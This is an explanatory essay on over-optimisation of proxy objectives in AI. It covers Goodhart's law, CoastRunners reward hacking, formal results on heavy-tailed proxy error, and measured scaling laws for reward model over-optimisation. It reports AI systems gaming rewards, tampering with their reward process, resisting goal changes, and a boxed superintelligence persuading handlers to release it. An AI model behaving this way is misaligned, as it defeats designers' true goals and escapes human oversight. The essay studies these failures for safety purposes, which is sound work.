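# Over-optimisation of proxy objectives by general AI systems, and limiting generality and power as a safeguard

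## Approximate objectives and general systems: the problem in outline

Designers of AI systems usually cannot specify exactly what they want, so they train a system on a proxy, something measurable that roughly stands in for it. Over-optimisation occurs when the system keeps getting better at the proxy while getting worse at what the designers want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known small example, an agent the company trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The trained agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went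 the wrong way, it scored on average about 20 percent higher than human players.

The agent had learned to score well by circling, which earned more points than anyone could earn by completing the course normally. More skill under the same scoring would therefore not have sent the boat back to the race. DeepMind (2020) traced the fault to the points for targets, since rewards given on the way to a goal can change which behaviour scores best, as they did here.

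The worry is that the same thing can happen wherever people use a measurable substitute for what they want, as they do nearly everywhere in machine learning. Often the substitute works well, as OpenAI said in the same post. The ordinary ways to score well usually involve doing the job, and a weak optimiser rarely finds others. A strong optimiser tries far more ways of scoring, and if some score higher without doing the job, it will tend to settle on them. In a game, the harm is limited to a burning boat. People disagree about how much more harm a highly capable system working across many domains could do, and about the remedy of deliberately holding such systems back.

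### Terms

The *true objective* is what the designers want, whether or not they can state it. In CoastRunners, it was to win the race. The *proxy objective* is the measurable approximation that they train or tell the system to pursue, which in this case was the score. A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, that a system uses to choose its actions or outputs. The boat's policy determined how it steered in each state of the game.

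*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high proxy scores. Suppose a teacher uses a program to grade essays. A student who has a language model write four essays and hands in the one that scores highest is applying light pressure. Picking the top scorer out of ten thousand, or training the model for a long time on the program's grades, applies heavy pressure. Strictly, *over-optimisation* is the range in which more pressure raises the proxy score but lowers the true objective. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. The lagoon loop is clearly reward hacking. It would also be over-optimisation if the boat had raced better earlier in training, but OpenAI did not report whether it had.

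Four more terms describe the system and its situation, and people often use them interchangeably. *Capability* is how well a system performs the tasks it can perform, and *generality* is how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was highly capable at chess but had almost no generality. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was more general but less capable at its tasks. The same network could add numbers, summarise, answer questions and write essays and poems, though it did many of these things unevenly. *Autonomy* is how far a system acts without human direction or approval. A program that answers a whole inbox overnight has more autonomy than one that drafts an email for someone to check. *Power* is the range of outcomes a system can bring about, given its capability and its access. The same model has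 more power with the password to a company's bank account than it has in a chat window.

A *superintelligence* is a system more capable than humans in virtually all domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in roughly this sense in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where Deep Blue fell short because it was good only at chess. He also expected generality and autonomy to arrive together. He thought a specialised superintelligence might remain a tool, while a general one could make its own plans and was better regarded as an agent. This link between generality and autonomy is a prediction and should not be built into the definitions.

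### How a language model acquires its objective

The boat's objective came from a single number in a game, but language models, which underlie today's chat assistants and most AI agents, get their objectives in stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains a network on an enormous body of text to predict the next word, and the resulting model continues text the way people write it. Much of the model's generality comes from this stage. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) contrasts it with older practice, in which developers trained each model for one task and got poor results on any other. The pretraining objective is already a proxy, because a good imitation of human text includes human mistakes. But because it trains the network to imitate, it puts little direct pressure on the network to bring about any particular result in the world.

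Reinforcement learning supplies that pressure. The model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. People cannot grade millions of answers, so developers automate the scoring, commonly in one of two ways.

One kind of score comes from a learned reward model. People look at pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second network learns to predict those preferences, and its predictions become the score. This score can fail to reflect an answer's quality because people sometimes approve of answers that are confident and wrong, and because the second network sometimes mispredicts what people would approve of. The other kind comes from an automatic checker, which suits work with a testable result. It compares the final figure in a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs a piece of code against a set of tests.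 Flattery does not affect a checker's score, but a program written to pass exactly those tests can score well even if it does nothing else properly.

Instructions add a further approximation on top of the training, because a user's request also leaves out most of what the user cares about.

Training on a proxy does not guarantee a system that aims at the proxy. Burden distinguishes outer from inner alignment. *Outer alignment* is the problem of finding a training objective that rewards the behaviour people want. *Inner alignment* is the problem of getting a system that is really doing the task. Training may instead produce one that only appears to do the task and has some unrelated goal. A model trained for approval might end up aiming at approval, usefulness, or something else that happened to go along with high scores. Over-optimisation is mainly an outer alignment problem, because it requires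 only that the optimisation process selects for the score, whatever the network aims at.

### From Wiener to the paperclip maximiser

The concern predates modern machine learning. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised it in a December 1959 lecture that *Science* published the next spring as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Checkers programs could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, and Wiener asked what would happen if a similar learning machine were built to decide when to launch a nuclear war. It could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might well win on points while the country was destroyed.

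Wiener's second example requires no intelligence. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener thought the danger came from speed as well as from the wrong goal, since people may find out what a fast machine is doing too late to stop it. Where they cannot step in, he wrote, they had better be sure that the machine's purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The boat in the lagoon had the wrong goal, but people could still stop it, which is why its behaviour is funny.

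In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart made a related point, drawing on British monetary policy: a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities put pressure on it for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the best-known version of Goodhart's law in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In Goodhart's setting the measure fails because people react to it. If sales staff are paid by the number of cars they sell, for example, some will sell cars at a loss. In CoastRunners the measure failed without anyone reacting to it, because the search reached a part of the game where scoring points no longer meant making progress. The law therefore covers more than one mechanism, and the mathematics differs between them.

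Bostrom applied the idea to superintelligence with his paperclip maximiser, which appears twice in his 2003 paper. The first use illustrates that a very intelligent system could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist attempts to change it. In the second, well-meaning programmers get the goal system wrong, and the machine converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Only the second use is about a badly specified objective, though popular retellings tend to merge the two.

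Bostrom took the example further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Burden presents it as a case of *perverse instantiation*, the book's term for a system achieving what its designers asked for in a way they did not foresee and would not have wanted. In Burden's retelling, the obvious fix of asking for one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown does not limit the system's effort, because the system can never be quite certain that it has made a million. Each recount makes it slightly more certain, so it always has a reason to count again and, in the extreme, to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

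The argument depends on a system that keeps increasing its probability of success, however small the gain and whatever the consequences. Burden points out that humans do not obviously maximise anything in this way, and considers it unclear whether generally intelligent machines would. A thought experiment cannot settle that question, but this one does show that a modest-sounding target does not by itself limit how hard a system optimises.

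### Restraining the system instead of perfecting its goal

If nobody can state the true objective perfectly, one response is to restrict the system instead. Bostrom was sceptical of this in 2003. He thought that a superintelligence on an isolated computer, with only a text channel to the outside, might talk its handlers into releasing it, and that it was better to give it benevolent goals. He nonetheless helped to explore restriction in *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which examined an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions and found that even this narrow design raised considerable difficulties.

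*Superintelligence* made the contrast systematic by distinguishing motivation selection, which tries to shape a system's goals, from capability control, which restricts what it can do. The EA Forum's entry on capability control lists Bostrom's methods, including boxing (confining the system), stunting (deliberately weakening it) and tripwires (shutting it down when it shows signs of danger). According to a book summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), either approach would have to be in place before a system became superintelligent, because it might be impossible to constrain afterwards. As Burden describes, Eric Drexler later proposed another kind of restraint, which would use many separate AI services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources, instead of one general agent.

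Discussion of "limiting AI" tends to run three different restraints together.

*Optimising less hard* reduces the pressure on the proxy without limiting the system's skills or range. A developer can stop training early, choose from fewer candidates, or penalise behaviour that strays far from a reference behaviour. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) proposed a method of the last kind, which pursues the proxy reward while staying close to the reference. For the boat, the reference could be recordings of people playing. Most people race, so a policy kept close to their behaviour would mostly race too.

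*Being less capable* means performing worse at the relevant tasks. A clumsier agent might never have managed the timing that the lagoon required, but it might also have raced badly.

*Being less general* means covering fewer domains, at whatever level of skill. The boat agent played a single game, so it was already about as narrow as a system can be. Its narrowness did not prevent the reward hacking, but it did keep the consequences inside the game.

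Boxing is none of these. It cuts a system's access, and so its power, while leaving the system itself as it was.

The three can vary separately. Deep Blue searched very hard in one domain, while a freshly pretrained language model covers many domains but barely optimises for results. Drexler's proposal makes each service narrow but does not require it to be weak, and together the services could outperform humans on a wide range of tasks.

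Evidence for one restraint need not support the others. If an experiment finds that a policy kept close to its starting behaviour continues to serve the true objective, that is a reason to limit optimisation pressure, but not a reason to think that a narrow or weaker system would be safe under full pressure. Reducing capability could even backfire. Burden reports an argument from the researcher Ben Garfinkel that understanding what an operator intends is part of a system's capability. If that is right, a system made weaker in general may also be worse at working out what its instructions mean.

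## When harder optimisation of a proxy makes outcomes worse

Limiting optimisation pressure is worthwhile only if, past some point, more pressure does harm. That point comes early for some proxies and never for others, depending on the kind of error in the proxy. A handful of mathematical results now show fairly precisely which kinds are dangerous.

### What counts as over-optimisation

Establishing over-optimisation requires comparing at least two levels of optimisation pressure, so examining a finished system once is not enough. The stronger pressure must produce a higher proxy score and a lower true value.

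A proxy can be quite inaccurate without harder optimisation ever making outcomes worse. If an essay-grading program gives every essay ten marks too many, the top-scoring essay is still the best one. If the program makes random mistakes instead, the top-scoring essay in a large pool will usually have too high a mark, because mistakes in its favour helped it come top. It may still be better than the top-scoring essay in a small pool. The gap between mark and quality can therefore keep widening as the pool grows, even while quality improves.

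One way to score well is to tamper with the reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use "tampering" to mean that an agent corrupts the process producing its reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the score. A student who edits the grading program's records is tampering, but one who pads an essay with phrases that earn marks is not. Skalse and colleagues count tampering as a special case of reward hacking and think the boundary is blurry, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other behaviour. Over-optimisation can also happen without tampering, as it did with the CoastRunners boat, which did not interfere with the score counter.

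A failure of inner alignment, in which the system has learned some goal other than its proxy, also differs from over-optimisation. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out that training almost never yields a model that fully satisfies its training objective, because data are finite, networks have limited capacity, and the search stops before it finds the best solution. Their example is a vision model that learned to associate insects with foliage and may fail when insects appear on unusual backgrounds. When it fails this way, the model scores badly on the new pictures even by its own training measure, whereas in over-optimisation the score on that measure keeps rising.

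People who say that optimising a proxy "backfired" could mean that the outcome is worse than it was at its best, or that it is worse than before optimisation began. Over-optimisation begins at the peak of true value, when the system is still better than it was before optimisation. With further optimisation, it may later fall below its starting level.

### An example with three answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. An answer's true quality is the probability that it is acceptable. Its proxy score is 60 percent true quality and 40 percent an irrelevant feature that people happened to reward.

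| Answer | Chance of being drawn | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The hack is the worst answer, but it has the highest proxy score because it is full of the irrelevant feature. This is easy to miss in ordinary use. Over the model's normal output, the proxy correlates with true quality at about 0.88 (calculated from Gans's numbers), and a person who reads twenty answers has roughly a two-in-three chance of never seeing the hack.

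Suppose n answers are drawn and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Gans does not work through this case, but the figures that follow are calculated from his numbers. The hack is kept whenever it appears. The good answer is kept if it appears and the hack does not, and the mediocre answer is kept only if all n draws are mediocre. Average quality is therefore 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

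| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that the hack wins | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |
| Without limit | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The first few draws improve quality a lot, because each one roughly halves the chance that every answer is mediocre. Each extra draw also raises the chance of a hack by up to two percentage points. Quality peaks at the fourth draw, when weeding out mediocre answers has little more to add. From n = 19, quality is below its starting level. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would not notice the decline.

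Making the hack rarer delays the decline in quality but does not prevent it. If the model produced the hack once in a million answers, with the rest split evenly between good and mediocre, average quality would not fall below its starting level until about 360,000 draws (again a calculated figure). That margin is ample for someone who draws ten answers but offers little protection when a process searches millions.

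Gans himself applies the pressure through training. The usual method trains a model to maximise the expected proxy score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. As the penalty's coefficient approaches zero, the trained model comes to give the hack every time and average quality falls to the same 0.4. The size of the hack's lead affects this result, whereas picking the best of n depends only on the ranking. The hack's proxy score is only 0.02 higher than the good answer's, so the coefficient has to drop below about 0.008 before average quality falls under 0.743 (arithmetic).

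Gans chose these numbers to make the point. Without the hack, more draws would only help. The example doesn't show whether real proxies have answers like this, or how rare and how bad they are.

### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures into four kinds, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart results from noise alone. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height is only loosely correlated with ability, so the tallest candidates will on average be less exceptional in ability than in height. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also the mildest kind, and *Embedded Agency* suggests that ordinary Bayesian statistics can deal with it by discounting high scores in proportion to how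 noisy they are. A coach can use discounting to estimate how good the tallest player will be, but if every candidate's score is equally noisy, it usually won't change whom the coach picks.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what the instruments can tolerate. Anyone who uses readings from ordinary days to predict damage will be wrong about storms. Sometimes the fault is in the model, as when a researcher fits a straight line to a short stretch of a curve, and sometimes the world behaves differently at the extreme. Gans's hack is an example of extremal Goodhart, because the proxy ranks common answers correctly by quality but fails on answers that rarely come up in ordinary use. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind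 as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the change can be sharp.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the grades without improving what the students have learned. An AI system that tampers with its reward does much the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a milder, hypothetical case for language models, in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to score length, and selecting for its score will yield longer answers that are no more informative.

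*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when a second party with its own goals understands a measure and works against its purpose. The stock example, which may be a legend, is the British reward for dead cobras in colonial India. People bred cobras to collect the reward, and there were eventually more cobras than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how true value rises and falls in language models, but it used models too weak to attempt adversarial strategies and warns that its curves may not hold for stronger ones.

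The categories help with diagnosing a failure, but not with predicting how severe it will be. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of the regressional kind, where the noise is normally distributed, selecting harder on the proxy still improves results on the goal. This does not hold for every kind of noise.

### Why the tail of the error decides the outcome

The tail of a distribution is its far end, and it is called light or heavy depending on how quickly extreme values become rare. Adult height has a light tail, so nobody is three times as tall as average. Some people are thousands of times richer than average because wealth has a heavy tail.

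A candidate with an extremely high proxy score may have a very high true value, a very large error in its favour, or some of both. The more selective the search, the more it matters whether extreme true values or extreme errors are rarer. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) formalises this by writing the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true value and ξ is the error, and examining the top scorers as the cut-off rises. In most of its results the error is independent of the true value, so good and bad candidates are equally prone to it.

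If true value and error both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), selecting harder keeps increasing the true value of what is selected. Enormous errors are so rare that a very high score nearly always combines true value and error in a fixed proportion, so true value rises with the score. The correlation between proxy and true value within the selected group shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule implies that a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 with true value stays informative until someone keeps only about one candidate in fifty billion (arithmetic).

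The result changes when true value has a ceiling and the error has a somewhat heavier, exponential tail. If true values lie between 0 and 1, the average true value of the selected candidates rises with the cut-off and then levels off. An exponential error that exceeds a given threshold exceeds it by the same amount on average, however high the threshold is. Beyond a certain cut-off, a good candidate's advantage over a bad one in clearing it therefore stops growing. Selecting harder then brings no benefit, but it does no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law.

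Power-law errors, which have a tail like that of wealth, are worse. If the cut-off is 100 and true values still lie between 0 and 1, the best possible candidate needs an error of at least 99 to get through and the worst needs at least 100. Under a power law those are almost equally likely, so quality hardly affects who gets through. As the cut-off rises, the average true value of the selected candidates rises at first, then falls sharply to the level that random selection would give. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it a strong Goodhart's law when the correlation between score and true value turns negative among the top scorers, as it does here while the average is falling.

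If the true value also has a power-law tail, the result depends on which tail is heavier. When the error's tail is lighter, the proxy becomes a steadily better guide to true value among the top-scoring candidates. When the error's tail is much heavier, the correlation between proxy and true value eventually becomes negative, but in one plotted case this happens only when the search keeps about one candidate in four million. With log-normal errors, computations suggest that true value rises, falls and then rises again as the search becomes more selective. The researchers could not prove this and doubt how robust it is.

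A high correlation between a proxy and the true goal in ordinary cases gives limited protection against over-optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, when the proxy's errors follow a heavy-tailed power law, a correlation of 0.9 makes it risky to select more narrowly than the top 49 percent of options by proxy score. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are rough and do not apply to every proxy.

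#### When errors are largest for the worst outcomes

If a proxy's error is independent of the true value, selecting on the proxy cannot, on average, make outcomes worse than no selection. A better candidate needs a smaller error to reach the threshold, so it is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. Harder selection can still lose the gains from milder selection. For the average outcome to be worse than with no selection, the error has to depend on the true value, as it does in Gans's example, where the worst answer has the most inflated score.

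El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a worst case in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, so most ordinary checks would not detect a problem. The error differs only in its tail, which gets slightly thicker as outcomes get worse. As the cut-off rises, the search increasingly picks candidates from where the tail is thickest, and their average true value falls without limit.

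This is an existence proof that uses a contrived distribution and requires true values to have no lower bound. But there are plausible reasons why errors might be largest for bad outcomes. For example, a fraudulent set of accounts can look better than any honest one because it doesn't have to match the real finances.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that heavier-tailed errors are more dangerous when the error is independent of the true value, but that this can reverse when the two are dependent. If true value and error are jointly normal and true value varies more than the error, the true value keeps rising as the proxy is optimised, even when the two are dependent. They call this case "benign", although the correlation between proxy and true value still vanishes at high proxy values. They also construct a case with a heavy-tailed error that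 tends to be large when the true value is small. Optimising the proxy then drives the true value to its minimum, and the fall is faster when the error's tail is lighter.

#### What real tails look like

There is little evidence about how heavy-tailed the error in real proxies is. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) extend the tail argument to language models trained with a KL penalty. If the error is light-tailed, relaxing the penalty can bring arbitrarily large real gains, but if it is heavy-tailed, some policies score arbitrarily high while being no more useful than the original model. They measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, which is reassuring about the models they tested. However, they warn that heavy tails are common elsewhere in the world and that future sources of reward may have them.

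El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback is one cause of heavy tails, because a deployed system changes the environment its designers tested it on. They simulate a recommender whose users' tastes drift towards whatever it has shown them. The designers know what the users intrinsically like but underestimate how easily those tastes shift. Across a wide range of possible algorithms, the designers' measure has a correlation of 0.8 with users' actual satisfaction. Of 100,000 candidates, the best has a true satisfaction score of about 56,500, while the one that looks best to the designers scores 986. The two differ only in how far the recommender moves after each response, which is set to 0.31 in the first and 0.19 in the second. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about practice.

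Maier and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default. They argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that the gap between a real objective and its proxy is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome. The first of these reasons seems right, at least for now, because tests on ordinary outputs reveal little about the rare events in the tails. But being unable to rule out a dangerous tail doesn't show that one exists, and the measurements by Kwa and colleagues are evidence against one in the reward models they examined. The argument supports caution about optimising far beyond what anyone has tested, but it doesn't establish that most proxies collapse.

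### When the proxy leaves something out

In the tail results, the proxy measures the right thing, but with error. A proxy may also measure only some of what people care about, which is probably the more common complaint about real objectives. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case in a setting with no random error.

In the model, the world has several attributes that people value, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so getting more of one attribute can require giving up some of another. The designer gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as it can.

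Their example is a content recommender with four attributes that matter: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose that no attribute can go below zero, that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and that diversity and well-being start at about 6.8 each. Overall utility is then about 17.6. Shifting attention towards revenue and engagement at first raises utility, which peaks at 20 when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy is then at 10 and can still rise. It peaks at about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at zero. Overall utility has by then fallen to 14.1, well below its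 starting value.

The general result holds because the robot can raise its score whenever an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. It can lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts. So if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. The robot lowers well-being only because maintaining it uses resources that could raise the score.

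How much damage this does depends on further conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation eventually pushes utility below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the proxy includes, provided that two things hold:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This is a loose statement of a mathematical condition called compactness. It holds, for example, if the total utility and total cost are sums over the separate attributes, if each extra unit of an attribute always costs at least some minimum amount, and if spending more on any one attribute brings ever smaller returns that shrink towards nothing.
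- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the numbers above, diversity and well-being stopped at zero, so the loss was limited. If they could go deeply negative, and if doing so freed up more resources, there would be no such limit.

The theorem also assumes that the proxy stays fixed and that the robot optimises it completely. It does not establish how soon the decline begins, and moderate optimisation may do a lot of good first.

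The assumption that attributes compete is probably right for most attributes at the limit, because time, money, attention and land are all scarce. But well short of the limit, some of the attributes a proxy leaves out support the ones it measures. For example, if users leave a platform when its community turns nasty, the recommender has to keep the community tolerable to earn ad revenue. Optimisation starts to harm the community when the system finds a way to earn that revenue without it, and a more capable system may be more likely to find one.

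Under different assumptions, optimising a proxy can help. If the robot leaves the omitted attributes exactly as they were, improving a suitably chosen proxy makes people better off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can benefit by repeatedly replacing the proxy with one that covers whatever they currently care about most, as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. Neither approach is easy to implement, and the first requires the robot to avoid changing things that nobody has listed.

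### How rare a safe proxy is

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward lowers the expected true reward. Such a proxy is safe to optimise however the optimisation goes. A proxy is hackable if the two rewards rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no plan that scores higher on it leaves fewer rooms clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

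Rough values cause similar trouble. If the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that counts all three equally is safe. If the kitchen is really worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone. A small difference in the true values can therefore make a proxy unsafe, and a designer who did not already know those values could not tell whether it was safe.

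That robot had only eight possible plans. Real policies can usually choose between actions at random, with probabilities that vary continuously. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so scores every policy equally. Any useful simplification of the true reward can therefore be hacked.

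The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. The two rewards are therefore like two tilted planes above the same floor, where each spot on the floor is a policy. Unless both planes slope in exactly the same direction, some step across the floor goes up on one and down on the other. The step can be tiny, so it does not help to consider only policies that already score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Restricting the choice to a finite list of policies does help. Skalse and colleagues show that for any such list with at least two policies that behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. They do not show that anyone could find it without knowing the true reward.

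This result is easy to overinterpret because the definition gives a trivial disagreement over two policies that nobody would ever use the same weight as a disaster. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that score high on the true reward and low on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so most such policies are no concern. Simple ones are an exception, because training may reach them early and then move on to policies that score higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The proofs also cover only environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step.

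*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a milder definition from Laidlaw. Under this definition, a proxy that has some correlation with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is much closer to what people fear. Gans's three-answer proxy is still hackable by this definition, since the policy that maximises it scores 0.4, against 0.743 for the original model. Many proxies that Skalse and colleagues would call hackable should not be hackable by this definition.

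The strict result also applies to AI systems given narrow tasks. Skalse and colleagues treat the reward for a small job, such as keeping a house clean, as a proxy for people's broader values, and conclude that the two will invariably be hackable. A reward that ignores those other values can therefore still conflict with them. This means a narrow objective is not automatically harmless, and any safety it has must come from limits on which policies the system can find or carry out. Experiments are needed to determine how often training finds harmful policies. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues thought that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice with some care.

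## Over-optimisation measured in trained models

In many experiments on trained models, though not all, true performance fell as the system optimised its proxy harder. More capable systems have often exploited their proxies more, but the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not follow this pattern on at least one coding benchmark.

### A reward model in place of human judges

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of a system's answers at many levels of optimisation pressure, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI instead used a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between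 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" applies optimisation pressure through best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and through reinforcement learning. It measures this pressure in both cases as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and only 10 nats at n = 60,000.

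On average, gold scores rose and then fell. With the starting model's score set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, α governs the early gains, and β governs how quickly further optimisation reduces them. Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If quality peaked at 54 candidates, the gain would disappear at about 440,000. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. These figures are all calculated from the formulas. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

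Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and only after more optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

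Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall, because the gold score would have kept rising if the true values and errors were normally distributed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation moved the answers away from those on which the proxy was trained.

The experiment's main weakness is that the gold standard was itself a model. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy's top-scoring answer out of ten was "A sponge". Its top answer out of 100 was a confused description of a tornado, which the gold model rated much lower. Its top answer out of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge, though few people would agree. The curves don't show any error that the gold model shares with its proxies, or any gap between what human labellers reward and what they want. There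 is some evidence from human judges, however. Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that a model that over-optimised a learned reward for summarising text wrote summaries that people judged to be worse, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt recount in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022).

The pattern also appears in some newer methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for true quality. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

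A bigger reward model is also not necessarily a better proxy. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs that each contained a good answer and a "hacked" one. On average, they preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 percent of pairs, depending on the model, but one scored only 21 percent on a test that involved removing the hedges from an answer. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. Gao and colleagues varied size within one family trained on the same labels, so their result does not carry over to comparisons between models that differ in other ways.

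### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible answer has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and allows the optimised policy to move at most K nats from the base policy. A fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain in true reward then cannot exceed

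σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit is the smaller of the two quantities. K matters because moving K nats from the base policy is roughly like choosing the best of eᴷ random answers, and the best of m normal draws beats the average by about σ√(2 log m). M matters because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer has no information about the rest, so even a perfect method can do no better than find the best of those 2pM.

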